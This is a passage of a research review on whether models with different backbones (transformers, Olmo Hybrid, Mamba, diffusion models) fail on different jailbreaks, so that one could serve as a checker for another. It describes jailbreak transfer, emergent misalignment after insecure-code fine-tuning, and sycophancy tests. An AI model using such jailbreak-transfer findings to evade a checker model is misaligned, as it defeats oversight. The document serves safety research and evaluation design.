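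A null result in one model would be weak evidence, because many transformers also show no effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open transformers on insecure code with two random seeds each. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. The effect usually appeared late in training, after the model had nearly mastered the coding task, so a study that trains too briefly may miss it.

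No published study appears to have tested emergent misalignment in a pure state-space or diffusion model. The pure recurrent models in the refusal experiments have only about 7 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent emergent misalignment in transformers of that size. A test on one of these models, such as Falcon-Mamba, would therefore need as a control a transformer of similar size that becomes misaligned under the same training.

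## Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid: a nearly matched pair

Qwen3.8 and Nemotron-3-Nano mostly resisted emergent misalignment, but neither has a matching transformer, so we can't tell whether the backbone was the reason. Safety rankings of released models can't isolate the backbone's effect either. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. The three safest were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which are transformers, and the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which is a hybrid.

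The hybrid's high rank is weak evidence about how its backbone affects safety. Alibaba also made an instruction-following version of Qwen3-Next, which was much less safe than the reasoning version and ranked below several ordinary transformers, including the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The two versions share a backbone and pretraining, so the gap must come from their later training or from the reasoning itself. Later training can also make a transformer far less safe. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters answered 7.9 percent of one set of harmful requests under a mild attack, and 58.6 percent after DeepSeek trained it on another model's reasoning.

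The scoring was uneven too. Li and colleagues ranked each model by the attack that worked best on it. Models that can answer with or without reasoning, such as GPT-OSS, faced the attacks in both modes and so had more chances to fail. The researchers draw no conclusion about architecture, because the models' safety data and training methods are not comparable.

A fair test needs two models that differ in their backbone and almost nothing else. In 2024, Waleffe and colleagues at NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter transformer and a Mamba-2 hybrid on the same data, and the hybrid did better on standard tests of ability. The closest public pair that also went through chat training is Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, two 7-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 (2026) announced the hybrid in March.

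### What changed besides the backbone

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model's backbone differs from Olmo 3's. A quarter of Olmo 3's layers use full attention, and the rest use sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid keeps the full-attention layers and replaces the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that Qwen3.5 also uses.

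Both models therefore have the same number of layers that can look up any earlier token exactly. Comparing them shows how recurrence differs from short-range attention, so even a clear result might not apply to a model with no attention, such as Falcon-Mamba.

Each unit of a Gated DeltaNet layer stores what it has read in a matrix $S$, which it updates at every token:

$$S_t=\alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\big(I-2\beta_t\,k_tk_t^\top\big)+v_tk_t^\top,\qquad y_t=S_tq_t$$

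- $k_t$ is the token's key, a vector of length 1, and $v_t$ is the value to store under it.
- $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the whole matrix survives.
- $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the layer removes whatever it had stored under the same key.
- $q_t$ is the query and $y_t$ the output.

If a later query matches the key, the output is the new value plus $\alpha_t(1-2\beta_t)$ times the old one. With $\alpha_t=0.9$ and $\beta_t=0.5$, the old value disappears, while values stored under unrelated keys keep 90 percent of their size. Mamba cannot selectively delete a value this way, so Gated DeltaNet might be less prone to the memory loss that Le Mercier and colleagues found in Mamba. However, several tokens with a small $\alpha_t$ would still clear the matrix.

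The recipes differ in several other ways. The table combines details from Merrill and colleagues with token counts from Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)*.

| | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.8 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Pretraining text | Original 7-billion-model mix, 5.93 trillion tokens | Improved mix from the larger Olmo 3, 5.50 trillion tokens |
| Learning rate | Falls in hand-set pieces | Falls along a smooth curve |
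| Mid-training | Original mix | Lightly filtered mix, batches twice as large, average of two runs |
| Training on long texts | Adjusts the signal that marks each token's position | Removes that signal |
| Reasoning examples | 45.4 billion tokens | 47.6 billion tokens, with added tool use |
| Instruction and preference data | Same | Same |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | None in the released models |

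The change in pretraining text is the biggest problem for a safety comparison, because training data strongly affected jailbreak failures in Chang and colleagues' transformers. Merrill and colleagues saw similar trends in the hybrid's pretraining scores in early trials with the original mix, but those scores did not measure refusal. Each model also comes from a single pretraining run, so ordinary variation between runs could explain part of any difference.

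On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, Olmo 3 scored 70.9 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0. When the researchers gave the hybrid Olmo 3's method of marking positions, it scored 76.9. More than half of the 14.1-point gain therefore came from a small change, removing the position signal. The researchers think removing it worked well because recurrent layers already track order, so the two changes may depend on each other.

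The hybrid is also the stronger pretrained model. It reached Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49 percent fewer training tokens. Greater ability could help a model recognize a disguised harmful request or write a more useful answer to one, so a safety gap between the two models could come indirectly from their difference in ability.

### Different results from the same post-training data

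Merrill and colleagues put the hybrid through three stages of Olmo 3's post-training. They trained it first on long worked examples of reasoning and then on examples of direct answers to instructions. Finally, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The instruction and preference data were identical to Olmo 3's.

| Test | Olmo 3, after instructions | Hybrid, after instructions | Olmo 3, after DPO | Hybrid, after DPO |
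|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.1 | 71.9 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 51.0 | 47.3 | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 65.1 | 66.7 | 79.6 | 72.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 7.2 | 8.8 | 20.4 | 10.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| Chat answers (AlpacaEval) | 21.8 | 25.6 | 43.3 | 56.3 |

The hybrid's lead in general knowledge came from pretraining and hardly changed afterward. In mathematics, the two models were about level after the instruction stage, and most of Olmo 3's lead appeared during DPO, which raised its AIME 2025 score by 13.2 points and the hybrid's by 1.4. AIME has only 30 problems a year, but the pattern was the same in both years and on MATH, so chance is an unlikely explanation. DPO helped the hybrid more on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares chat answers, raising its score by 30.7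 points and Olmo 3's by 21.5.

The same preference pairs changed the two models by very different amounts. If refusal examples can also have unequal effects, the models could refuse different requests even after training on the same safety data. They could also have diverged in sycophancy, but the AlpacaEval gain doesn't show whether they did, because a judge may prefer an answer for its accuracy, style or flattery.

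Nathan Lambert, who led the post-training, writes in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that his "best guess" is that the hybrid may be a different enough student to need different teachers from the stronger models that produced most of the early post-training data. That is plausible, but the recurrent layers may not cause the difference, because the hybrid's pretraining text and how it handles positions also changed. Merrill and colleagues mention the long-text training as another possible cause.

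Some of the gap may come from the software that runs the models. The hybrid's scores fell sharply unless the researchers switched off two optimizations. One of these, compilation, slightly changes how numbers are rounded. A recurrent layer computes each state from the previous one, so small errors can build up over a long answer, whereas an attention layer doesn't recompute the keys and values it has cached. Storing the recurrent state more precisely restored similar scores even with compilation on, which supports this explanation. The published comparison used the safer settings, but Merrill and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap further.

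### Where the models' predictions differ

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, looked for the kinds of text that each model predicts better. They gave both models the same passages and calculated, for every token $x_i$,

$$\Delta_i=\log p_{\text{hybrid}}(x_i\mid x_{<i})-\log p_{\text{transformer}}(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the hybrid gave the actual token a higher probability. In ordinary prose, the average was 0.0384 (a probability about 3.9 percent higher) for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.0238 (about 2.4 percent higher) for function words, such as "the" and "of". The hybrid's advantage almost vanished for tokens that completed a long passage repeated from earlier in the text, which a model can predict by copying. It was also smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones.

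Controlled tests gave a similar split. In one, the prompt linked two entities to different attributes and continued with 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler, after which the model had to identify which entity had a given attribute. The hybrid did better than chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at some intermediate ones. In another, the model had to close a bracket or tag that the prompt had opened, and the transformer did better than the hybrid at every distance.

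Li and Merrill attribute these differences mainly to architecture. Theory gives this some support. Recurrent layers of this kind can track a long series of changes, such as repeated swaps of two variables in a program, while a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot in general. But the hybrid's improved pretraining text could also have helped it predict content words, since predicting them depends heavily on knowledge.

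A comparison of smaller, more closely matched models makes the architectural explanation more convincing. Li and Merrill compared three one-billion-parameter models that Merrill and colleagues had trained on matched data: a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model. The largest gap in loss between the transformer and the hybrid was about 0.06 over all tokens and about 0.12 on content words that did not complete a repeated phrase.

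The purely recurrent model is especially relevant to behavioral independence. Late in training, its average loss was about the same as the transformer's. It predicted non-repeated content words better, but its loss on repeated five-token stretches was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than that of either model with attention. Two models with equal attack success rates could likewise fail on different requests.

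These results suggest looking for differences in refusal where the harm depends on facts from earlier in a conversation. Suppose a user mentions that a neighbor has a severe peanut allergy and, much later, asks how to hide the taste of peanuts in a cake for that neighbor. A model that keeps better track of people and their attributes may be more likely to notice the danger. The hybrid has no obvious advantage when a request states its harmful purpose. This is only a hypothesis, because Li and Merrill measured how well the models predict ordinary text, and a difference of a few percent in a token's probability will often leave the answer unchanged.

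The full-attention layers may also behave differently in the two models. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the recurrent layers in both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 hybrids help build the queries that attention uses to look up earlier text. Damage to a recurrent state might therefore misdirect a hybrid's attention, even when the attention layers still hold the relevant information.

### Safety at each stage of Olmo 3

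Merrill and colleagues say they have not considered how switching to a hybrid affects safety, and suggest comparing the models on safety evaluations in future work. No later study appears to have made this comparison.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the transformer, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, at every released stage. At each stage, the model answered 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, once each. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave real help with the request. The last column shows how often SORRY-Bench's own judge found that the model had fulfilled the request.

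| Stage | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Fulfilled, SORRY-Bench's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning examples | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Instruction examples | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |

Most of the improvement came before DPO. The pretrained model's 39.0 percent is not quite comparable with the later figures, because that model received the requests as plain text to continue, while the later models received them in a chat format. A pretrained model may also produce off-topic text, which counts as safe.

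DPO made Olmo 3 less safe. The change on SORRY-Bench was small, from 13 unsafe answers to 23, but on AILuminate, which has many more requests, the unsafe rate nearly doubled. Unsafe answers also increased when scored by SORRY-Bench's judge. Reinforcement learning had no consistent effect, lowering one unsafe rate and raising the other.

DPO is also the stage where the hybrid's ability scores diverged most from Olmo 3's. The same preference data could have weakened the hybrid's refusals either more or less than it weakened Olmo 3's. The released hybrid stops after DPO, so its results should be compared with Olmo 3's 5.3 and 8.9 percent rather than with the finished model's figures.

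Latif and colleagues also tested five versions of Olmo 3 that Ai2 had trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, without the instruction stages. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3 percent for a version trained to follow instructions to 55.7 percent for one trained on general tasks. With the architecture and pretraining fixed, later training alone produced rates from 3.0 to 55.7 percent. Unless the two models' post-training matched closely, differences in it could easily hide an effect of the backbone.

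The judge and the software could also create a false difference. The two judges in the table disagree widely, so the same one would have to score both models. Latif and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At the highest temperature they tried, the text became incoherent and SORRY-Bench's judge counted no requests as fulfilled. If rounding errors garbled a hybrid's answers, the hybrid could look safe for the same reason.

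## Experiments that would test for behavioral independence

Suppose researchers ran the missing comparison and found that Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid each answered 5 percent of harmful requests. The equal rates would not show whether the models failed on the same requests or on entirely different ones, so a test of behavioral independence has to compare the models prompt by prompt.

### Counting shared failures

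Two models that each fail on 100 of the same 1,000 jailbreak prompts could share anywhere from 0 to 100 failures. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be $1{,}000\times0.1\times0.1=10$.

Some prompts are harder than others, though. Suppose each model fails on 2 percent of 800 easy prompts and 42 percent of 200 hard ones, which still makes 16 + 84 = 100 failures. If only difficulty connects the models, the expected number of shared failures is

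$$800\times0.02^2+200\times0.42^2\approx0.3+35.3\approx36$$

A researcher who compared the 36 shared failures with 10 would wrongly infer a common weakness, because the hard prompts account for all of the overlap.

To write this generally, let $a_i$ be 1 if model A fails on prompt $i$ and 0 if it does not, and define $b_i$ the same way for model B. With $N$ prompts and an overall failure rate $p_A$ for model A, the shared-failure rate $J$ and B's failure rate given that A has failed are

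$$J=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i b_i,\qquad P(B\text{ fails}\mid A\text{ fails})=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i a_i}=\frac{J}{p_A}$$

In the example, B fails on 10 percent of A's failures if their failures overlap only by chance, and on 36 percent if prompt difficulty also contributes. As a checker, B would then catch 64 percent of A's failures instead of 90 percent. The catch rate can be different when A checks B. If A fails on 50 prompts and B fails on those 50 and 150 more, B catches none of A's failures, while A catches three quarters of B's.

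If $w_g$ is the share of prompts in difficulty group $g$, the rate that difficulty predicts is $J_0=\sum_g w_g\,p_{A,g}\,p_{B,g}$. The excess overlap, as a fraction of the most that the failure rates allow, is

$$E=\frac{J-J_0}{\min(p_A,p_B)-J_0}$$

Behavioral independence means that $E$ is zero or less. With 68 shared failures in the example, $E$ would be 0.5.

Existing measures correct for less than this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with the rate their overall accuracies predict. In the example with 36 shared failures, error consistency is 0.29, where 0 means chance agreement, even though difficulty alone explains the overlap.

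In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) add a correction for each question, using other models to estimate how strongly its wrong answers attract models in general. But they still use overall error rates to predict how often two models are both wrong, so failures on hard questions can still look like a shared weakness.

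### Why the baseline is a second transformer

$J_0$ is the weak point in the formula because nobody has a measure of difficulty that is independent of the models. Researchers could call a prompt hard if many other models fail on it. But if those models are all transformers, a weakness specific to transformers would count as difficulty, and the formula would subtract the effect the researchers were looking for.

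Comparing pairs of models largely avoids this problem. Suppose researchers train two transformers and a Mamba model on the same data, using different random seeds for the transformers to vary their initial weights and data order. They then test all three models on the same prompts, so prompt difficulty raises the overlap in failures for every pair. If a transformer and the Mamba model share fewer failures than the two transformers do, the change of backbone may have added some independence.

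The researchers also need a second Mamba run, in case Mamba models simply vary more from run to run. Let $S$ be the average correlation between two models' failure rates on each prompt, with T for transformer and M for Mamba. The effect of the backbone is then

$$\Delta=\tfrac12\,(S_{TT}+S_{MM})-S_{TM}$$

If $S_{TT}=0.81$, $S_{MM}=0.79$ and $S_{TM}=0.70$, a difference in backbone lowers the correlation by 0.10. If $S_{MM}$ were 0.60 instead, the effect would be almost zero, although the transformers would still resemble each other more than they resembled the Mamba models.

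A new seed already changes a lot. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 between separate runs. Of the prompts that broke one of their models at least 90 percent of the time, 75.0 percent also reached that rate on another fine-tuned copy of the same pretraining run, 60.9 percent on a separate run with the same data, and 58.7 percent on a run with different data.

Models pretrained from the same seed can still differ. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, and the results correlated at 0.844 on average with the original and with each other. That is much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on that dataset than to the 0.985 for copies of one run. Tiny differences in how the processors carry out the arithmetic were apparently enough to change the course of training. Sharing only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, had no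 detectable effect. A study of backbones therefore gains little from matching data order, but it needs several runs of each design.

### Jailbreak transfer among transformers

A jailbreak transfers when an input that works on one model also works on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied transfer among 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 attacks to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it was to someone with the harmful aim. The average score measured a jailbreak's strength, and the highest score measured its success.

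The two models' internal representations were compared on 10,000 harmless instructions. An instruction's neighbors in each model were the 100 others with the closest activations, and the similarity score measured how much the two models' sets of neighbors overlapped. If the models share 50 of the 100 neighbors for every instruction, the similarity is 50 divided by the 150 distinct neighbors, or 0.33.

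Jailbreaks that were strong on one model were more likely to succeed on another, and strength predicted success better when the models were more similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The researchers then deliberately made some models more similar. They trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing. With Gemma 2 as the teacher and Qwen2.5 as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three teacher-student pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then succeeded more often on the teacher. This is better evidence of causation than the correlation, though it comes from only three pairs. Training a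 student on a third model's answers would help show whether the gain depends on imitating the target model.

A later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that persona role-play transfers far more often than requests written in cipher. An estimate of independence therefore depends on the mix of attacks, so researchers should report it separately for each kind of attack.

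All 20 models were autoregressive transformers. The results suggest that a Mamba model would share a transformer's failures to the extent that it represents text similarly, but they don't show how similar the two models' representations are. The measure would be easy to apply because it doesn't require a rotation between their activation spaces. For a diffusion model, the result would again depend on the denoising pass.

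### Judges, ability and shared teachers

If a judge's mistakes are tied to particular prompts, they can exaggerate how much two models' failures overlap. Suppose neither model fails, but 50 of the 1,000 prompts use a template that makes the judge mistake refusals for compliance. Both models then appear to fail on exactly the same 50 prompts. If the judge instead made mistakes on a random 5 percent of each model's answers, only two or three would coincide. Random mistakes also hide real overlap.

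Chang and colleagues' main judge put the average failure rate at 52.8 percent, and a check against human labels lowered it to 27.8 percent. On 1,200 answers that two of the researchers labeled, the correlation between copies of one run was higher than the correlation between separate runs by 0.156 using the human labels and 0.203 using the judge's. The judge's labels may therefore overstate this gap, though the human figure is uncertain (0.036 to 0.294).

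Judges can also favor some models over others. Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade other models' answers to knowledge questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after a correction for accuracy. If this carries over to safety, a transformer judge might treat a transformer and a Mamba model differently. A good study would use judges from different model families and have people label a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include enough prompts on which only one model appears to fail, because those prompts are the evidence for independence.

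Differences in ability can look like independence. A model that cannot read a cipher will not answer a harmful request written in it, however poor its safety training. To control for this, researchers can put a harmless request in the same template and keep only the prompts for which both models can answer the harmless version. They can also compare checkpoints with equal scores on ordinary tests and, separately, checkpoints with equal amounts of training. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so a gap in similarity between two weak models may not persist in stronger ones.

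Two models trained on the same teacher's outputs may share more weaknesses than their different backbones would suggest. Stronger models wrote much of the text used in post-training, and Angell and colleagues' distillation experiment suggests that harmless answers alone can pass on some of a teacher's weaknesses. Using the same data for both models is still the right way to isolate the backbone's effect, but the result would understate how independent two models with different teachers could be.

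### Prompts, answers and training runs

A thousand prompts are too few to estimate precisely how often B fails where A fails. If A fails on 100 of them and B fails on 36 of those 100, the 95 percent margin of error is about 9 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points takes nearly 1,000 failures by A, or about 10,000 prompts at a failure rate of 10 percent. The number actually needed is higher, because test sets reuse templates and requests, so their prompts are not independent observations.

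Each prompt also needs several answers. Angell and colleagues collected ten per prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five, the judge's scores spanned the full range from 0 to 1. Chang and colleagues used 20 answers per prompt and corrected for the remaining noise. If two models' measured failure rates correlate at $r$, the corrected correlation is $r/\sqrt{\rho_A\rho_B}$, where $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the reliabilities of the two models' rates, meaning how well each model's rates agree across separate batches of answers. With reliabilities of 0.9, a raw correlation of 0.72 becomes 0.80. Without the correction, a model with more erratic answers would look more independent.

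The number of training runs matters most, and adding prompts cannot make up for having too few runs. In Chang and colleagues' study, a single model's average failure rate typically differed from the long-run average for its data by 3.4 points, and averaging three pretraining runs reduced this difference to 2.0 points. Margins of error have to reflect the number of models rather than the number of pairs. Tieman and Markou estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole models, because each of their 38 models appears in 37 of the 703 pairs.

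### Testing the Olmo pair

The easiest experiment would compare Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid as they are, after preference training, the last stage they share. Researchers would give both models plain harmful requests, a range of jailbreaks, and harmless requests that sound harmful, and collect 20 answers to each. They would keep the system prompt, answer length and judges the same, and use the slower software settings that the hybrid needs. The jailbreaks should include conversations in which the harm depends on something the user said much earlier, because the hybrid may have an advantage there, based on Li and Merrill's results.

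The sycophancy test would use questions that both models nearly always answer correctly. In one condition, the user confidently suggests a wrong answer. In the other, the user repeats the question without an opinion, to show how often the models change their answers anyway. A program can score multiple-choice answers, which avoids judge-model errors. If the two models share many failures on both sycophancy and refusal, judge error is a less likely explanation for the overlap.

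The comparison lacks a second pretraining run of either model. The correlation between runs of Chang and colleagues' smaller transformers can serve as a rough reference. It was 0.784, 0.770 and 0.814 at 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters, with no steady trend, but seven billion is far above that range. Repeating only the post-training, with the examples in a new order, would show how closely copies of each Olmo model agree.

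A correlation near 0.8 between the Olmo models would not suggest that the backbone matters. The change in pretraining text could explain a slightly lower value. A correlation of 0.6 would be hard to explain that way and would justify more pretraining runs, though one pair of models could not establish the cause. A value above 0.9 would mean that the models agree more than separate runs usually do, which would suggest an effect of their shared post-training data or repeated judge errors.

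### Crossing the backbone with the objective

To separate the effects of backbone and generation method, researchers need all four combinations: an autoregressive transformer, an autoregressive Mamba model, a diffusion transformer and a diffusion Mamba model. The last was long missing, but *DiffuMamba* (Singh, Ostapenko and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can be built. Each DiffuMamba block adds the outputs of two Mamba-2 layers, one reading forward and one backward, so that the model can use the words on both sides of a blank.

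They trained it alongside a diffusion transformer and a hybrid, using the same data, tokenizer and masking schedule. The table shows the largest versions, which the researchers call 1.3-billion-parameter models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

| Diffusion model | Parameters | Perplexity | Average on five tests of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.29 billion | 22.7 | 33.8% |
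| DiffuMamba | 1.68 billion | 21.4 | 38.1% |
| Hybrid, one attention layer in five | 1.53 billion | 20.2 | 38.2% |

DiffuMamba has 30 percent more parameters than the transformer and needs about 25 percent more computation per token on texts of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training. Singh and colleagues argue that the larger size is fair because DiffuMamba needs less computation per token on texts of 8,000 tokens. None of the models has had safety fine-tuning, and the researchers tested language quality and speed, not refusal. A safety experiment would have to equalize the training computation and then use the same examples to teach every model to refuse.

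Pretraining three models for each of the four combinations of backbone and objective gives 12 models, which form 66 pairs. Twelve pairs differ only in their seed and provide the baseline. Eighteen differ in backbone, 18 in objective and 18 in both. A well-funded group could afford this at about one billion parameters, and Chang and colleagues have shown that models of that size can learn enough refusal behavior to study. At seven billion parameters, one run takes about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours by the estimate they cite, so 12 runs would take about 180,000.

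If all four kinds of pair correlate at about 0.8, changing the backbone or the objective adds no more independence than a second run of the same transformer. If only the pairs with different backbones fall well below the baseline, some failures depend on attention or on recurrence. A drop only in the pairs with different objectives would suggest that some failures depend on how the models learn to refuse or how they generate text. If the drop for pairs that differ in both ways is much larger than the sum of the two separate drops, the two differences reinforce each other, and a diffusion Mamba model would be the best candidate to check an ordinary transformer.

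Switching from an autoregressive to a diffusion objective also changes how the models process the prompt, because ordinary diffusion models process it in both directions. Adding diffusion models that process the prompt from left to right, as DiffusionGemma does, would separate this effect from that of the objective. The main comparison should leave out fill-in attacks, because autoregressive models cannot receive them in the same form.

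Three runs per combination could detect a large effect but probably not a small one. Correlations between pairs of Chang and colleagues' three released base models, all trained on the same data, ranged from 0.793 to 0.833, so a drop of 0.03 could easily be noise.

Evidence from ordinary test questions suggests modest expectations for behavioral independence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. A shared base architecture raised this by 7.6 percentage points and a shared developer by 6.6, but models with the same architecture often share data or even weights. Goel and colleagues concluded from a preliminary analysis that included Mamba that alternative architectures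 "may not be enough to increase diversity". Neither study measured refusal.

### One model, both ways of writing

DiffusionGemma can write by diffusion or left to right with the same weights, so an experiment on it needs no new pretraining. Researchers would give both modes, and Gemma 4, the same harmful requests, jailbreaks and sycophancy questions, then compare the failures prompt by prompt. Because the two modes share weights, the baseline would be the difference in failures between two batches of answers from the same mode. Researchers would also vary the randomness of left-to-right writing to measure how much an ordinary change of settings alters the failures.

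Jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request should mostly succeed in both modes, because the model processes the prompt identically in each. Jailbreaks that try to make the model begin by agreeing could work in just one mode, because only diffusion can revise the opening words.

If the two modes' failures overlap as much as those of two batches from one mode, the failures come from the weights and how the model processes the prompt, and generating text by diffusion adds no protection of its own. If they overlap less on the attacks that force agreement, a developer could generate an answer in each mode and treat disagreement as a warning. If they overlap less on every kind of attack, researchers should first rule out a loss of coherence in the left-to-right mode as the cause. None of these results would show how diffusion training affects a model built from scratch.

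### The same architecture on different data

An effect of the backbone is hard to interpret without a comparison, and the obvious one is the effect of changing the data. Chang and colleagues have already done most of this experiment for pretraining data. A different dataset lowered the correlation by only 0.032 beyond the effect of a new run, less than a fifth of the drop from the new run alone.

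All the models in that comparison had the same safety fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much different refusal examples would change the overlap. Chang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of three models with safety data from other public sources, and the gap between copies of one run and separate runs was almost the same, 0.178 compared with 0.175. That supports the finding about pretraining runs, but testing the effect of refusal examples would require comparing two copies of one run that learned to refuse from different examples.

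Researchers could take three transformer pretraining runs on each of two datasets and fine-tune each resulting model separately on two sets of safety data, giving 12 fine-tuned models. A different teacher model should write the responses in each set, using the same requests, so that the experiment also measures the effect of sharing a teacher. The two sets should be the same size and have the same proportion of refusals. As a control, researchers would fine-tune each pretrained model twice on the same set, with the examples in a different order each time.

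The result would show how much the backbone, the pretraining data and the safety data each affect the correlation. If changing the backbone lowered the correlation by about 0.03, it would add no more independence than changing the pretraining dataset, and much less than training the same transformer again. A drop of 0.15 or more beyond the effect of a new training run would justify using a different architecture for a checker. If the safety data had the largest effect, a developer would do better to train the checker on different refusals than to replace its attention layers.
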